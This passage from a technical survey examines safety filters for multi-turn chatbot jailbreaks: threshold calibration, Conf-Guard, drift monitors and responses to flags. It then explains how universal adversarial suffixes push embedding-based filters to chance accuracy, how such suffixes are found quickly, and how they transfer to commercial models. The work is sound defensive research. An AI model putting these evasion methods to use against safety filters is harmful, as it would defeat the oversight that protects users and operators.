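where ε is the highest false alarm rate the operator will tolerate. With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most 9. With fewer than 99 conversations, no threshold can meet a 1% limit, and the operator would have to switch the monitor off.

The harmless conversations must also be as long as real ones. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, note that every attack in the CoSafe dataset has three user messages and every harmless conversation has one. Counting messages separates the two groups perfectly, and a threshold set on one-message conversations would cause many more false alarms on longer ones.

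Calibrating the threshold cannot make up for a score that separates harmful from harmless conversations poorly. When Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard to score red-team conversations, false alarms stayed within the limit, but the share of harmful conversations caught levelled off below 80%. The share caught came close to 100% on a dataset of single exchanges, with a detector trained for that task.

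### A hundred attacks in a million conversations

With 10 attacks among 10,000 harmless conversations, most flags from Hu and colleagues' two-level detector would be wrong, and the share of wrong flags would rise as attacks became rarer. The table applies the detector's rates (it catches 92.1% of attacks and flags 2.8% of harmless conversations) to its benchmark and to a million live conversations that include 100 attacks.

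| | Benchmark | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 14,038 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that are attacks | 41.7% | 0.01% |
| Attacks flagged | 5,393 | 92 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 229 | 27,997 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 95.9% | 0.3% |

For half of the live flags to be correct, the detector could flag only 92 harmless conversations in the million, or 0.0092%. That is about 1/300 of its actual rate. To confirm a rate that low, a tester would need to run more than 30,000 harmless conversations without a single flag.

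The detector's probabilities need the same correction. Hu and colleagues trained the detector on conversations of which 49% were attacks. Suppose that in such a mixture, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. When only 100 conversations in a million are attacks, the same score means odds of about 1 to 1,070, or just under 0.1%. An operator who treats 0.9 as near certainty will stop about a thousand harmless conversations for each attack at that score.

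A better way to combine the messages' scores can reduce false alarms. A weighted average is a poor choice because it can never exceed the highest single score, so ten messages that each score 0.3 get the same result as one. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) instead adds the highest risk so far, how persistent the risk is, and how many different suspicious categories appear. This method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations, a rate that would still produce about 12,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

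### How Conf-Guard chooses the threshold

An operator can also set the threshold by fixing the share of attacks that the system must stop. Conf-Guard, the method by Zhang and colleagues, does this with a running score and a set of known attacks. In the description below, a high score means danger. The paper uses the opposite sign, but the method is the same.

1. After each turn, the system scores the conversation so far, including the answer that the guarded model has written but the user has not yet seen.
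2. If the score reaches the threshold, the system withholds that answer and ends the conversation.
3. To choose the threshold, the operator collects n attack conversations and marks the first harmful answer in each. The operator then records the highest score up to and including that answer. Any threshold at or below this score would have stopped the attack in time.
4. The operator picks the highest threshold that would have stopped at least γ(n + 1) of the n attacks in time, where γ is the target share.

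A stop counts only if it comes before the harmful answer, because risk scores often rise late. THRD, the scoring method by Ma and colleagues, gave 69.4% of attack conversations a risk score of 4 or more at the second turn and 91.9% at the fourth. A high score at the fourth turn is too late if the harmful answer came at the second.

Suppose the operator has 99 attacks and a target of 90%. The operator must stop at least 0.9 × 100 = 90 of them, so the threshold is set at the 90th-highest recorded score. A new attack's highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions above, below or between the 99 recorded scores. It reaches the threshold in 90 of those positions, so the chance of stopping the attack in time is 90%.

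A small calibration set limits the share of attacks the operator can promise to stop. With 15 attacks, the highest possible target is 15/16 = 93.75%. A 95% target would require the threshold to stop 15.2 (0.95 × 16) of the 15 attacks, so the operator could meet it only by ending every conversation at the start. A 99% target needs at least 99 attacks.

The system is formally guaranteed to stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ, provided that the attack resembles the calibration attacks in a sense explained below. This guarantee holds for any score. Even a filter that scored conversations at random could stop 90% of attacks, but it would also stop a similar share of harmless conversations. The false refusal rate therefore shows how good the score is, and the guarantee does not limit that rate.

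The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With 99 attacks, about 6% of such sets would produce a threshold that stops fewer than 85% of future attacks. Schirmer and colleagues describe a stricter calibration for operators who want more certainty about the one threshold they will use. To have 95% confidence of stopping at least 90% of attacks, an operator must choose a threshold that stops 95 of the 99 instead of 90, by an exact binomial calculation. The stricter threshold will cause more false refusals.

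Zhang and colleagues found no violation of the guarantee in any of their 78 main test configurations. The guarantee also held in trials with only 15 to 60 calibration attacks, and the results with 60 were close to those with 416.

Calibration also depends on which turn is labeled as the first harmful answer. If the label comes one turn too late, calibration counts a late stop as timely. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label the turns in their attacks and had three people check a tenth of the conversations in three datasets. The people agreed with the model labels 95.5% of the time, but all three agreed with one another on only 90.4% of turns.

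### Distance from harmless answers

Conf-Guard's simplest score is the logarithm of the jailbreak probability from an existing filter. Zhang and colleagues add a second score that measures how unusual the latest answer is. The operator first computes text embeddings for a reference set of harmless answers. The score is the average distance between the latest answer's embedding and the five nearest embeddings in that set.

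An operator can build this score from harmless conversations alone, which are much easier to collect than attacks. But a harmless answer about a rare subject may get a high score because it is unusual, and an attacker may get a low score by keeping the answer close to ordinary text. The score also depends on the embedding model, so an attack that moves the embedding could lower it.

Conf-Guard can combine the two scores in several ways. It can add them and compare the total with one threshold. It can stop a conversation when either score crosses its own threshold. Calibrating each threshold to stop 90% of attacks is then enough to meet a 90% target, since the two scores together catch at least as many attacks as either one alone. Or it can stop a conversation only when both scores have crossed their thresholds. To guarantee 90% under this rule, each threshold must stop 95% of attacks, because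 an attack escapes if either score misses it, and two miss rates of 5% can add up to 10%. The best rule varied with the filter and the dataset.

### Results at 5% false refusals

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when each system refused 5% of harmless conversations. The six test sets are the same as in the comparison of Llama Guard 3 with and without history. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the answers for the human-written MHJ attacks.

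| Attacks | Guarded model | Best single filter | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by humans | Told to comply | 56.2% (Qwen3Guard) | 47.2% |
| Written by humans | Default | 31.4% (Qwen3Guard) | 19.8% |
| Written by Gemini | Told to comply | 13.0% (WildGuard) | 12.5% |
| Written by Gemini | Default | 9.6% (HarmBench) | 10.1% |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | Told to comply | 3.8% (WildGuard) | 3.4% |
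| Written by GPT-4.1 | Default | 5.8% (WildGuard) | 3.8% |

The comparison slightly favours the single filters, because the best one was chosen from the results themselves, while Zhang and colleagues chose Conf-Guard's filter and rule on separate data. Even so, the differences on machine-written attacks are too small to mean much. The gains on human-written attacks are larger but uncertain, because the 47.2% is 42 of 89 attacks, with a margin of error of about 10.6 percentage points either way.

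An operator could promise little protection at this false refusal rate. The calibration target that produced 5% false refusals was to stop only 44.5% of the human attacks, although the system stopped 52.8%. To stop more, the operator has to refuse more harmless conversations. The next table gives the success rates of the same attacks at other settings, with WildGuard as the underlying filter.

| Harmless conversations refused | WildGuard alone | WildGuard with Conf-Guard |
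|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| 5% | 62.9% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The second score helped most when the operator could tolerate few false refusals, and it made no difference at false-refusal rates of 10% or above. Stopping about four-fifths of these attacks meant refusing 15% of harmless conversations, which few chatbot operators would accept.

Human attackers may be better than automated ones, but the harmless conversations also differed. The human-written sets used real WildChat logs, while the others used machine-written conversations. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, flagged none of the machine-written harmless conversations but 13.5% of the real ones in the set where the guarded model was told to comply. At least part of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of recognising that real conversations are harmless.

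The default model's figures are lower partly because it refused about half of the human-written attacks by itself. Conf-Guard counts these refused attacks as stopped, so its guarantee covers the filter and the guarded model together. An operator who replaces the guarded model needs to recalibrate.

### Attackers who change after calibration

The guarantee assumes that the calibration attacks and the new attack are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If someone shuffled all 100 conversations, nobody could do better than chance at picking out the new one. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may change tactics in response to the model's answers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a developer hires attackers at random from a fixed pool, and the guarantee covers the next attacker from that pool.

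The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who studies the finished system. Suppose the 10% of calibration attacks that got through were all written as scenes from a play. An attacker who discovers this can write every later attack the same way, and the system may stop none of them. The calculation is still correct for the original 99 attacks, but it no longer describes the new ones.

The guarantee applies to one conversation, so an attacker can improve the odds by repeating the same method in new conversations. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

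To see how Conf-Guard handles a change in attacks, Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others (Crescendo, ActorAttack and Foot in the Door, which starts with small requests). Conf-Guard still met its target with most of the underlying filters, but failed with some, including Prompt Guard 2. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild because the same language model wrote the old and new attacks, and nobody had tuned the new ones against Conf-Guard.

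An operator can also watch for signs that the calibration is out of date. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Persist-3, a monitor that reads a stream of attack prompts and compares the guarded model's activations with those for each known attack method. For each prompt and known method, it calculates roughly what share of that method's calibration prompts are at least as unusual as the new prompt. A small share is evidence that the prompt came from a different source. Persist-3 averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if every known method fits badly three times in a row. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review.

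Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and an alternative that remembers the whole stream detected 64.8%. When Qian and colleagues added either monitor to an existing filter, the share of originally successful jailbreaks that the system escalated rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the method assumes that the stream consists of attacks. In live traffic, where nearly every prompt is harmless, the operator would first have to separate out the attacks, and a new kind of attack may be the hardest to find.

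### What to do when a conversation crosses the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens next. If C_f is the cost of acting on a harmless conversation and C_m is the cost of missing an attack, acting is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds

C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly ending a conversation, the operator should end conversations when the probability of an attack reaches about 0.1%, which is roughly what a score of 0.9 meant in the earlier example. If a second check is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as ending the conversation, the operator should run it from about 0.01%. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for severe responses. Mishra and colleagues list warnings, added friction, logging and a stricter policy among the milder options.

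Refusing one answer is a modest burden on a harmless user, who can rephrase the question and carry on. But it also shows an attacker which message went too far. If the attacker deletes that message and retries, as the automated Crescendo program does, a detector that reads only the edited conversation will miss the deleted message.

Conf-Guard ends the conversation, which removes the earlier answers that a multi-turn jailbreak builds on. But a harmless user who is stopped by mistake also loses that context, and an attacker can open a new conversation and repeat the steps that worked. Ending the conversation is therefore more effective if the operator also keeps a record of earlier attempts.

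Switching to a weaker model is gentler than either. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the user sees a notice, and the weaker model answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The original request stays in the conversation, so it may trigger the filter again after a switch back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without falling back to another model. For some categories, including biology, it charges for requests that it refuses before any output, to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. It says these categories have the fewest false positives.

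The fallback made it easier to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later reduced these blocks by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retraining it. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced them, but it would probably have missed dangerous requests more often.

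Telling users about a flag helps attackers find the boundary, but a hidden response leaves legitimate users unable to explain or appeal a bad result. Anthropic made one of Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible in June, after telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff." The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Escalating a flagged conversation to a stronger filter only delays a harmless user, as in the cascades described earlier. In the million-conversation example, the first detector flags 92 attacks and about 28,000 harmless conversations. If a stronger filter catches 90% of those attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, 83 attacks and 280 false alarms remain, so 23% of the final flags are correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because a harmless conversation that one filter wrongly flags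 is more likely to be wrongly flagged by another.

Human review is practical only after such a reduction. At two minutes per conversation, the first detector's flags would take 936 hours to review, and those left by the stronger filter would take about 12. Schirmer and colleagues mention human review as a possible response but did not test it. Most users will not wait for a person to approve an answer, so review is better suited to decisions that can be made later, such as whether to close an account. Reviewers will also disagree about some cases, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators did on nearly one turn in ten.

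## How one suffix can mislead a filter built on text embeddings

Calibrating a threshold helps only if harmful text tends to score higher than harmless text, and a universal adversarial suffix can remove that tendency. To keep the arithmetic simple, the detective-novel example used a suffix that moved the request's embedding a long way, from (3, 4) to (0, 5). Real suffixes move embeddings a shorter distance, and they work on many texts because the embeddings of unrelated texts already point in similar directions.

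### Stored examples and small classifiers

Companies sell both kinds of embedding-based filter, those that compare a text with stored examples and those that apply a small classifier.

Kong makes gateway software that connects a company's applications to language models. The gateway can embed an incoming prompt and compare it with stored lists of allowed and forbidden prompts, according to Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*. The release notes in *AI Semantic Prompt Guard* show that Kong was still fixing faults in its filters in September 2026.

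Microsoft's *Custom categories* describes a service that combines an embedding search with a light classifier so that operators can react quickly when a new kind of harmful content appears. An ordinary blocklist catches only exact matches. According to Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, the operator supplies a few examples and the service starts detecting similar content.

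NVIDIA's jailbreak detector instead uses a trained classifier, a random forest. Its training data came from three public datasets that together list 8,213 prompts, 1,852 of them jailbreak attempts. Galinkin and Sablotny point out that retraining the random forest takes far fewer resources than retraining a transformer, because the embedding model stays the same. But for the same reason, retraining doesn't change how a suffix affects the embeddings.

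Speed is another attraction, although *Reflex-Guard* (2026) notes that earlier work on embedding-based filters did not measure their delay.

### The mean direction

Most embedding models scale every vector to length 1, so each text is a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. If the points were spread evenly, they would cancel out and their average would be close to zero. Liang and colleagues found instead that the points lie in a band around one direction. If e(s) is the embedding of a text s, then

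ē = the average of e(s) over many texts

e* = ē / |ē|

where e* is the mean direction. The length |ē| measures the crowding. It would be 0 if the embeddings cancelled out and 1 if they were all identical.

In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) measured this length for 38 models, using 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, and found values from 0.19 to 0.86. The typical model's embeddings are probably less crowded than these figures suggest, because they deliberately added models with long means. One model, with a length of 0.79, appears to be the embedding model that NVIDIA lists as part of its *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* detector. That is a reason to test the detector, but a long mean alone doesn't prove that a short suffix can exploit it.

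The mean direction depends mostly on the model and much less on the language of the text. For one multilingual model, Ren and colleagues found an angle of only 13 degrees between the mean for English and the mean for ten languages combined.

The length of the mean also determines how similar two unrelated texts look on average:

average of e(s) · e(t) = ē · ē = |ē|²

An average similarity of 0.71 therefore implies a mean vector of length √0.71 ≈ 0.84. The two research groups, which share two members, measured these quantities separately, so the relation can be checked.

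| Embedding model | Average similarity of texts (Liang and colleagues) | Its square root | Measured length of the mean (Ren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

### Two ways to move any text

Liang and colleagues looked for positive suffixes, which make a text more similar to all other texts, and negative suffixes, which make a text less similar to a paraphrase of itself.

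Most of the experiments used sentence-t5-base, an embedding model with 110 million parameters. The best single-word positive suffix raised the average similarity between texts from 0.71 to 0.79, and the best single-word negative suffix lowered the average similarity between a text and its paraphrase from 0.96 to 0.89. Both results used whichever number of repetitions worked best, up to 16, so a defender should expect to see the same word several times in a row. Among suffixes made of several different words, the best positive one reached only 0.75, but two negative ones lowered the similarity between a text and its paraphrase to 0.85, further than any single word did.

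The theory in the paper concerns an ideal positive suffix. It assumes that there is a word w such that, for any two texts s and t,

cos(e(s + w), e(t)) ≥ c

where s + w is the text with the word added and c is a number close to 1. The researchers prove that any such word must push every text towards the mean direction. In their notation the bound is √(1 − tan²θ) with cos θ = c, which simplifies to

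cos(e(s + w), e*) ≥ √(2 − 1/c²)

The proof has two steps. First, if the suffixed text is close to every other text, it must also be close to their average. Second, if one point is close to all the texts, they can't be very spread out, so their average vector must be long. For c = 0.95, the bound is √(2 − 1/0.9025) = 0.94.

The proposition is correct, but its assumption doesn't fit the model in the experiments. Averaging over all the other texts t gives

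average of e(s + w) · e(t) = e(s + w) · ē = |ē| × cos(e(s + w), e*)

A cosine is never more than 1, so no suffix can raise the average similarity above |ē|, which is 0.84 for sentence-t5-base. Therefore c can't exceed 0.84 either. At c = 0.84, the proposition guarantees a cosine of only 0.77 with the mean direction, which is less than the 0.84 that ordinary texts already average.

The equation above is more useful than the proposition because it needs no assumption about the suffix. For a given embedding model, raising a text's average similarity to other texts is the same as moving its embedding towards the mean direction.

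Liang and colleagues also use this relation, but they omit the factor |ē| and treat the average similarity as the cosine with e*. This doesn't affect their ranking of words, because the factor is the same for every word, but it does affect estimates of how far a suffix moves a text. Their 0.71 and 0.79 are averages over pairs of texts, as the table above confirms, so dividing them by 0.84 gives the cosine with the mean direction.

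### How much of the meaning is left

A simplified model shows how large the effect is. Suppose every ordinary embedding has a shared part of the same size along the mean direction, and a perpendicular content part that carries the text's meaning. Suppose also that a positive suffix changes the sizes of the two parts but not the direction of the content part.

On sentence-t5-base, the shared part of an ordinary text is √0.71 = 0.8426. The embedding has length 1, so the content part is

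√(1 − 0.71) = 0.54

With the best positive suffix, the shared part grows to 0.79/0.8426 = 0.9376, and the content part shrinks to

√(1 − 0.9376²) = 0.35

The suffix has removed about a third of the content part, although the average similarity rose by only 0.08.

| Text | Average similarity to other texts | Shared part | Content part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| With a positive suffix | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
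| With a word that pushes away from the mean direction | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The last row comes from another experiment in the same paper. Liang and colleagues also tried words that push a text away from the mean direction, expecting they might work as an attack. Filters did not get worse, and some got better. One explanation, based on the simplified model, is that these words make the content part larger.

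The same model helps with negative suffixes. If c is now the cosine between the content parts of two ordinary texts, their similarity is

0.71 + 0.29 × c

All the useful information therefore lies between about 0.71 and 1, so a small change in similarity can reflect a large change in content. A similarity of 0.96 between a text and its paraphrase corresponds to c = 0.25/0.29 = 0.86. If a negative suffix doesn't change the shared part, a similarity of 0.89 corresponds to c = 0.18/0.29 = 0.62, which means the angle between the two content parts has grown from about 30 to about 52 degrees.

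### Independent evidence and possible causes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) separately found much the same effect without starting from the mean direction. In *Sticking to the Mean*, they examined 40 embedding models and found 868 vocabulary entries that, when inserted eight times, pull the similarity of two sentences towards a fixed value. The similarity usually rises, because most pairs start below that value, but it can also fall.

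This follows from the geometry. If a suffix pushed a text all the way to the mean direction, the text's similarity to any ordinary text would be 0.84, whether the two had been unrelated or nearly identical beforehand. Chen and colleagues found about 0.8 for sentence-t5-base. Their definition requires the similarity to end up near a typical value rather than near 1. That requirement describes real suffixes better than the proposition's assumption does.

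These entries can also harm other uses of embeddings. On a search test with sentence-t5-base, inserting one cut the score from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting an ordinary word lowered it only to 28.5. Some other models' scores barely fell.

Nobody has fully explained why such words exist. Liang and colleagues suggest that training moves common words away from the region that would distort embeddings, while rare words stay roughly where random initialisation put them, and a few happen to lie in that region. Chen and colleagues' list gives this some support, since about 7% of its entries are special markers and 22% contain characters from outside the English alphabet. But other entries are ordinary English words, so rarity can't be the full explanation.

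Chen and colleagues also examined the attention weights in sentence-t5-base, which determine how much each token influences the others. In the middle layers, the suffix tokens received unusually high weights more often than ordinary words did, and the difference grew towards the last layers. A text's embedding may therefore mainly reflect the suffix. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and present it for one model.

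### From a shifted embedding to a wrong decision

A shifted embedding doesn't always help the attacker. Suppose a filter blocks any prompt with a similarity of at least 0.9 to a stored forbidden example, and the content parts of a harmful prompt and the example have a cosine of 0.7. The similarity is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.7 = 0.91, so the filter blocks the prompt. With a positive suffix on the prompt, the formula becomes

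0.79 + 0.54 × 0.35 × c = 0.79 + 0.19 × c

and the similarity is 0.92. The filter still blocks it. A harmless prompt with a cosine of 0.6 would go from 0.88 to 0.90 and might cause a false alarm.

A negative suffix is a greater danger to this filter. The best single-word negative suffix lowers the average similarity between a text and its paraphrase to 0.89, which is just low enough for a reworded forbidden prompt to evade a threshold of 0.9. A list of allowed prompts is vulnerable to positive suffixes instead. If the system accepts any prompt with a similarity of at least 0.75 to an allowed example, a positive suffix can get an unrelated prompt accepted by raising its similarity from 0.71 to 0.79. These cases follow from the simplified model, and Liang and colleagues did not test either kind of list.

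A positive suffix can get a forbidden request past a trained classifier by lowering its score. Suppose the classifier measures how far an embedding extends in a "harmful" direction and flags anything above 0.47. A forbidden request scores 0.54, and a harmless question on the same subject scores 0.40. Adding the suffix lowers the request's score to 0.35, so the filter misses it and ranks it as less harmful than the question. If this happens to many pairs, the AUC falls.

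Liang and colleagues give a broader reason to expect errors. The embeddings of ordinary texts vary very little along the mean direction, and a suffix moves a text's embedding outside this narrow range. A classifier trained on ordinary texts had almost no training examples there, so its scores may be arbitrary.

### Three classifiers and a 13-second search

To test the attack on filters, Liang and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on sentence-t5-base embeddings, using JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks:

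- logistic regression, which adds up the numbers in the embedding with learned weights
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between harmful and harmless examples
- a small neural network with two hidden layers

They built an input filter and an output filter with each classifier, then attacked all the filters with one positive and one negative suffix. The AUC fell close to the 0.5 of random guessing for every classifier. This suggests that the weakness lies in the embeddings and that an operator can't remove it by choosing a different small classifier.

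However, the test used only two suffixes and one fairly old embedding model, although the researchers also report lower AUCs on three larger models. They did not test a random forest, which NVIDIA uses. An operator also can't tell from an AUC how many attacks would get through at a particular threshold.

The attack also takes little computing time to prepare. A search through all 32,100 vocabulary entries of sentence-t5-base took 16 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. Once the researchers knew the mean direction, they found the same suffixes in 13 seconds, more than 4,000 times as fast. This faster method needs only the embeddings that the model returns, while one that uses the model's internal parameters took 72 seconds.

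The mean direction was more useful for finding positive suffixes than negative ones. The two best positive suffixes were the first and second candidates from the 13-second method, while the two best single-word negative suffixes were the 23rd and the 1,690th. This is consistent with the geometry, because a negative suffix works by changing the content part.

An operator therefore gains little by keeping known suffixes secret or blocking them one at a time. An attacker who can query the embedding model can replace a blocked suffix faster than the operator can update the filter.

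### Subtracting the mean

Liang and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining of the embedding model. The operator estimates the mean from a large amount of ordinary text, subtracts it from each embedding, and scales the result back to length 1:

ẽ(s) = (e(s) − ē) / |e(s) − ē|

In the simplified model, an ordinary text has the vector (0.843, 0.539), with the shared part first. Subtracting the mean (0.843, 0) leaves only the content part, which scales to (0, 1). For a text with the positive suffix, the subtraction gives

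(0.938, 0.348) − (0.843, 0) = (0.095, 0.348)

This vector has length 0.361, so its cosine with the content direction is 0.348/0.361 = 0.96. Before the repair it was 0.35.

The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a suffix usually has some meaning of its own. Suppose 0.30 of the remaining 0.348 lies in the direction of the original content and the rest comes from the suffix. The cosine after the repair is then 0.30/0.361 = 0.83. Subtracting the mean can't separate the meaning of the suffix from the meaning of the request.

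In tests on the three classifiers, the repair greatly reduced the drop in AUC and sometimes eliminated it. It also raised the AUC on texts without a suffix, for both input and output filters, so on this evidence the operator doesn't have to give up accuracy on ordinary text to protect against suffixes.

The operator has to apply the same correction to all stored examples and retrain any classifier on the corrected embeddings. Similarity thresholds also need to be lowered, because unrelated texts now have an average similarity close to 0 instead of 0.71. An old threshold of 0.9 corresponds to (0.9 − 0.71)/0.29 = 0.66 on the new scale. Leaving it at 0.9 would make the filter miss many paraphrases it used to catch.

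The operator also has to compute the mean from text that the embedding model processes in the same way as live traffic. Some embedding models accept an instruction, such as a request to classify the text that follows. Ren and colleagues found that a classification instruction turned one such model's mean by 30 degrees and lengthened it from 0.85 to 0.93. If the operator subtracted the plain-text mean from embeddings made with the instruction, a shared part of about 0.46 would remain. The average content part in that setting is only about 0.38, so most of the crowding would remain.

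### Removing the whole shared part

Ren and colleagues compared subtraction with a second correction, which removes everything that points along the mean direction:

e′(s) = (e(s) − (e(s) · e*) e*) / |e(s) − (e(s) · e*) e*|

They argue for the second correction, called projection, because an operator can only estimate the mean from a sample. Subtraction carries any error in the estimate's length into every embedding, while projection depends only on the estimate's direction, so this error largely disappears.

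Projection also looks better against a positive suffix. In the simplified model, it removes the whole shared part of 0.938, however much the suffix has enlarged it, and leaves a cosine of exactly 1 with the content direction. But Ren and colleagues measured only ordinary performance, so there is no direct evidence that projection stops an attack.

On ordinary tasks, projection clearly improved classification for 29 of the 38 models and clearly harmed it for none. The gains were small. For five models studied in detail, projection changed the average score across all tasks by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points, and subtraction raised it by between 0.03 and 0.59 points. Centring the embeddings without scaling them back to length 1 had almost no effect.

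Search performance was less consistent, and both corrections made it worse on sentence-t5-base, the model on which Liang and colleagues demonstrated the repair. An operator who uses the same embeddings for search and moderation should therefore correct only the copy that goes to the filter. A filter that looks for the nearest stored example works much like a search engine, so its operator should measure the correction's effect before relying on it.

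### Why standardisation fails

Standardisation, a routine way to prepare data for a classifier, offered little protection when Liang and colleagues tested it in the same way as their own repair, and in some cases it made the AUC worse. Standardisation subtracts the mean from each number in the embedding and divides by that number's standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies.

They explain the failure by the shape of the band. Ordinary embeddings vary little along the mean direction, so dividing by the standard deviation enlarges exactly the movement that the suffix causes. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 along the mean direction and 0.3 along the content direction. After subtraction, the suffixed text in the example is at (0.095, 0.348). Standardisation turns this into

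(0.095/0.03, 0.348/0.3) = (3.17, 1.16)

The cosine with the content direction is 1.16/3.37 = 0.34, about the same as with no repair at all.

This example assumes that one coordinate of the embedding lies exactly along the mean direction. In a real model the mean direction is usually spread over many coordinates, so the effect would be weaker and the explanation is only plausible. Full whitening rescales the directions in which embeddings actually vary, so it should amplify the suffix more reliably. Ren and colleagues did not test whitening under attack, but it lowered ordinary performance on all five models they tried, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Some of the unevenness that whitening removes seems to carry useful information.

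### Suffixes chosen after the repair

Liang and colleagues measured the recovery in AUC against the same suffixes they had found on the original embeddings. An attacker who knows that the filter subtracts the mean would instead look for suffixes that work on the corrected embeddings. The paper's appendices do not include such an adaptive attack, and neither does the follow-up by Ren and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not test any repair.

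The repair should permanently weaken positive suffixes, because the average similarity a suffix can produce is at most the length of the mean embedding, and the repair makes that length much smaller. If the corrected embeddings had a mean of length 0.1, no suffix could raise the average similarity above 0.1, however long the attacker searched.

This limit doesn't apply to every suffix that could fool a classifier. An attacker only has to move harmful texts across one boundary, and a word might do that by shifting their content parts towards something harmless, without making the texts similar to texts in general. Negative suffixes already change the content part. The correction would also remove the shortcut that cut the search to 13 seconds, but the exhaustive search took only 16 hours on one processor, so an attacker could still run it, as could an operator who wants to run the missing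 test.

*SafeGuider* (2025) describes a filter that reads the same text embedding that an image generator works from. Attackers who knew the filter's design succeeded at most 1.84% of the time. Their prompts had to keep their harmful meaning in the embedding for the generator but lose it for the filter. This conflict is weaker in a chatbot because the guarded model reads the text itself, so a suffix can distort the filter's embedding without hiding the request from the guarded model.

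*PromptSafe* (2025) reports a weaker result for a toxicity classifier that also takes text embeddings as input. An adaptive attack lowered the classifier's average score for harmful prompts from 0.99 to 0.59 and raised its average score for harmless ones from 0.07 to 0.34. The attack changed the numbers in the embedding directly. A chatbot user can only change the text and may not be able to produce the same embeddings, so the result probably overstates what a suffix could do to a similar filter.

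## Testing whether a suffix works on other texts, models and tasks

Liang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one fairly old embedding model, so an operator who uses another model needs to know how far their results carry over. Suppose someone finds a word that hides a question about the murderer's name from the reading-club filter. The word might also hide other forbidden questions from that filter, or work on another club's filter that uses a different embedding model. If the filter is a general model that answers whatever question its operator sets, the word might also cause errors on another task, such as deciding whether a message is an advertisement.

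Whether a suffix works on other texts, on other models and on other tasks are separate claims, and each implies a different risk. If a suffix works on unseen texts, an attacker can reuse it without searching again. If it transfers between models, the attacker can find it on a private copy of a different model, leaving nothing in the operator's logs before the attack. If it transfers between tasks, the attacker can use one company's application to find a suffix and then attack another's.

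### From classifiers to chatbots

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings that push a model towards a chosen answer on any input from a dataset. Some of their models decided whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%, averaged over the five best words. The researchers used two models to find these words, which worked just as well on a third model not used in the search. But on pairs that contradict each other, the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points. A suffix that hides one kind of text may therefore be much less effective at hiding another.

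Wallace and colleagues found that the effective words matched biases in the training data, which may be one reason they transferred. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), strings found on one sentiment classifier lowered the accuracy of another by 18% to 34%, even though the two were trained on different sets of reviews.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the method to chat models. Their suffixes make the guarded model comply with a request rather than make a filter misjudge it. On Llama 2, one suffix found using 25 harmful requests worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new ones, so it worked almost as well on unseen requests.

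They then tried suffixes found on small open models against commercial ones, using 388 requests.

| Guarded model | No suffix | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The attacker gets several tries in the last column, so its figures overstate how well any single suffix transfers. PaLM 2 also looks weaker than it was, because the researchers sampled eight answers from it and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful.

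### An average suffix and the best of fifty

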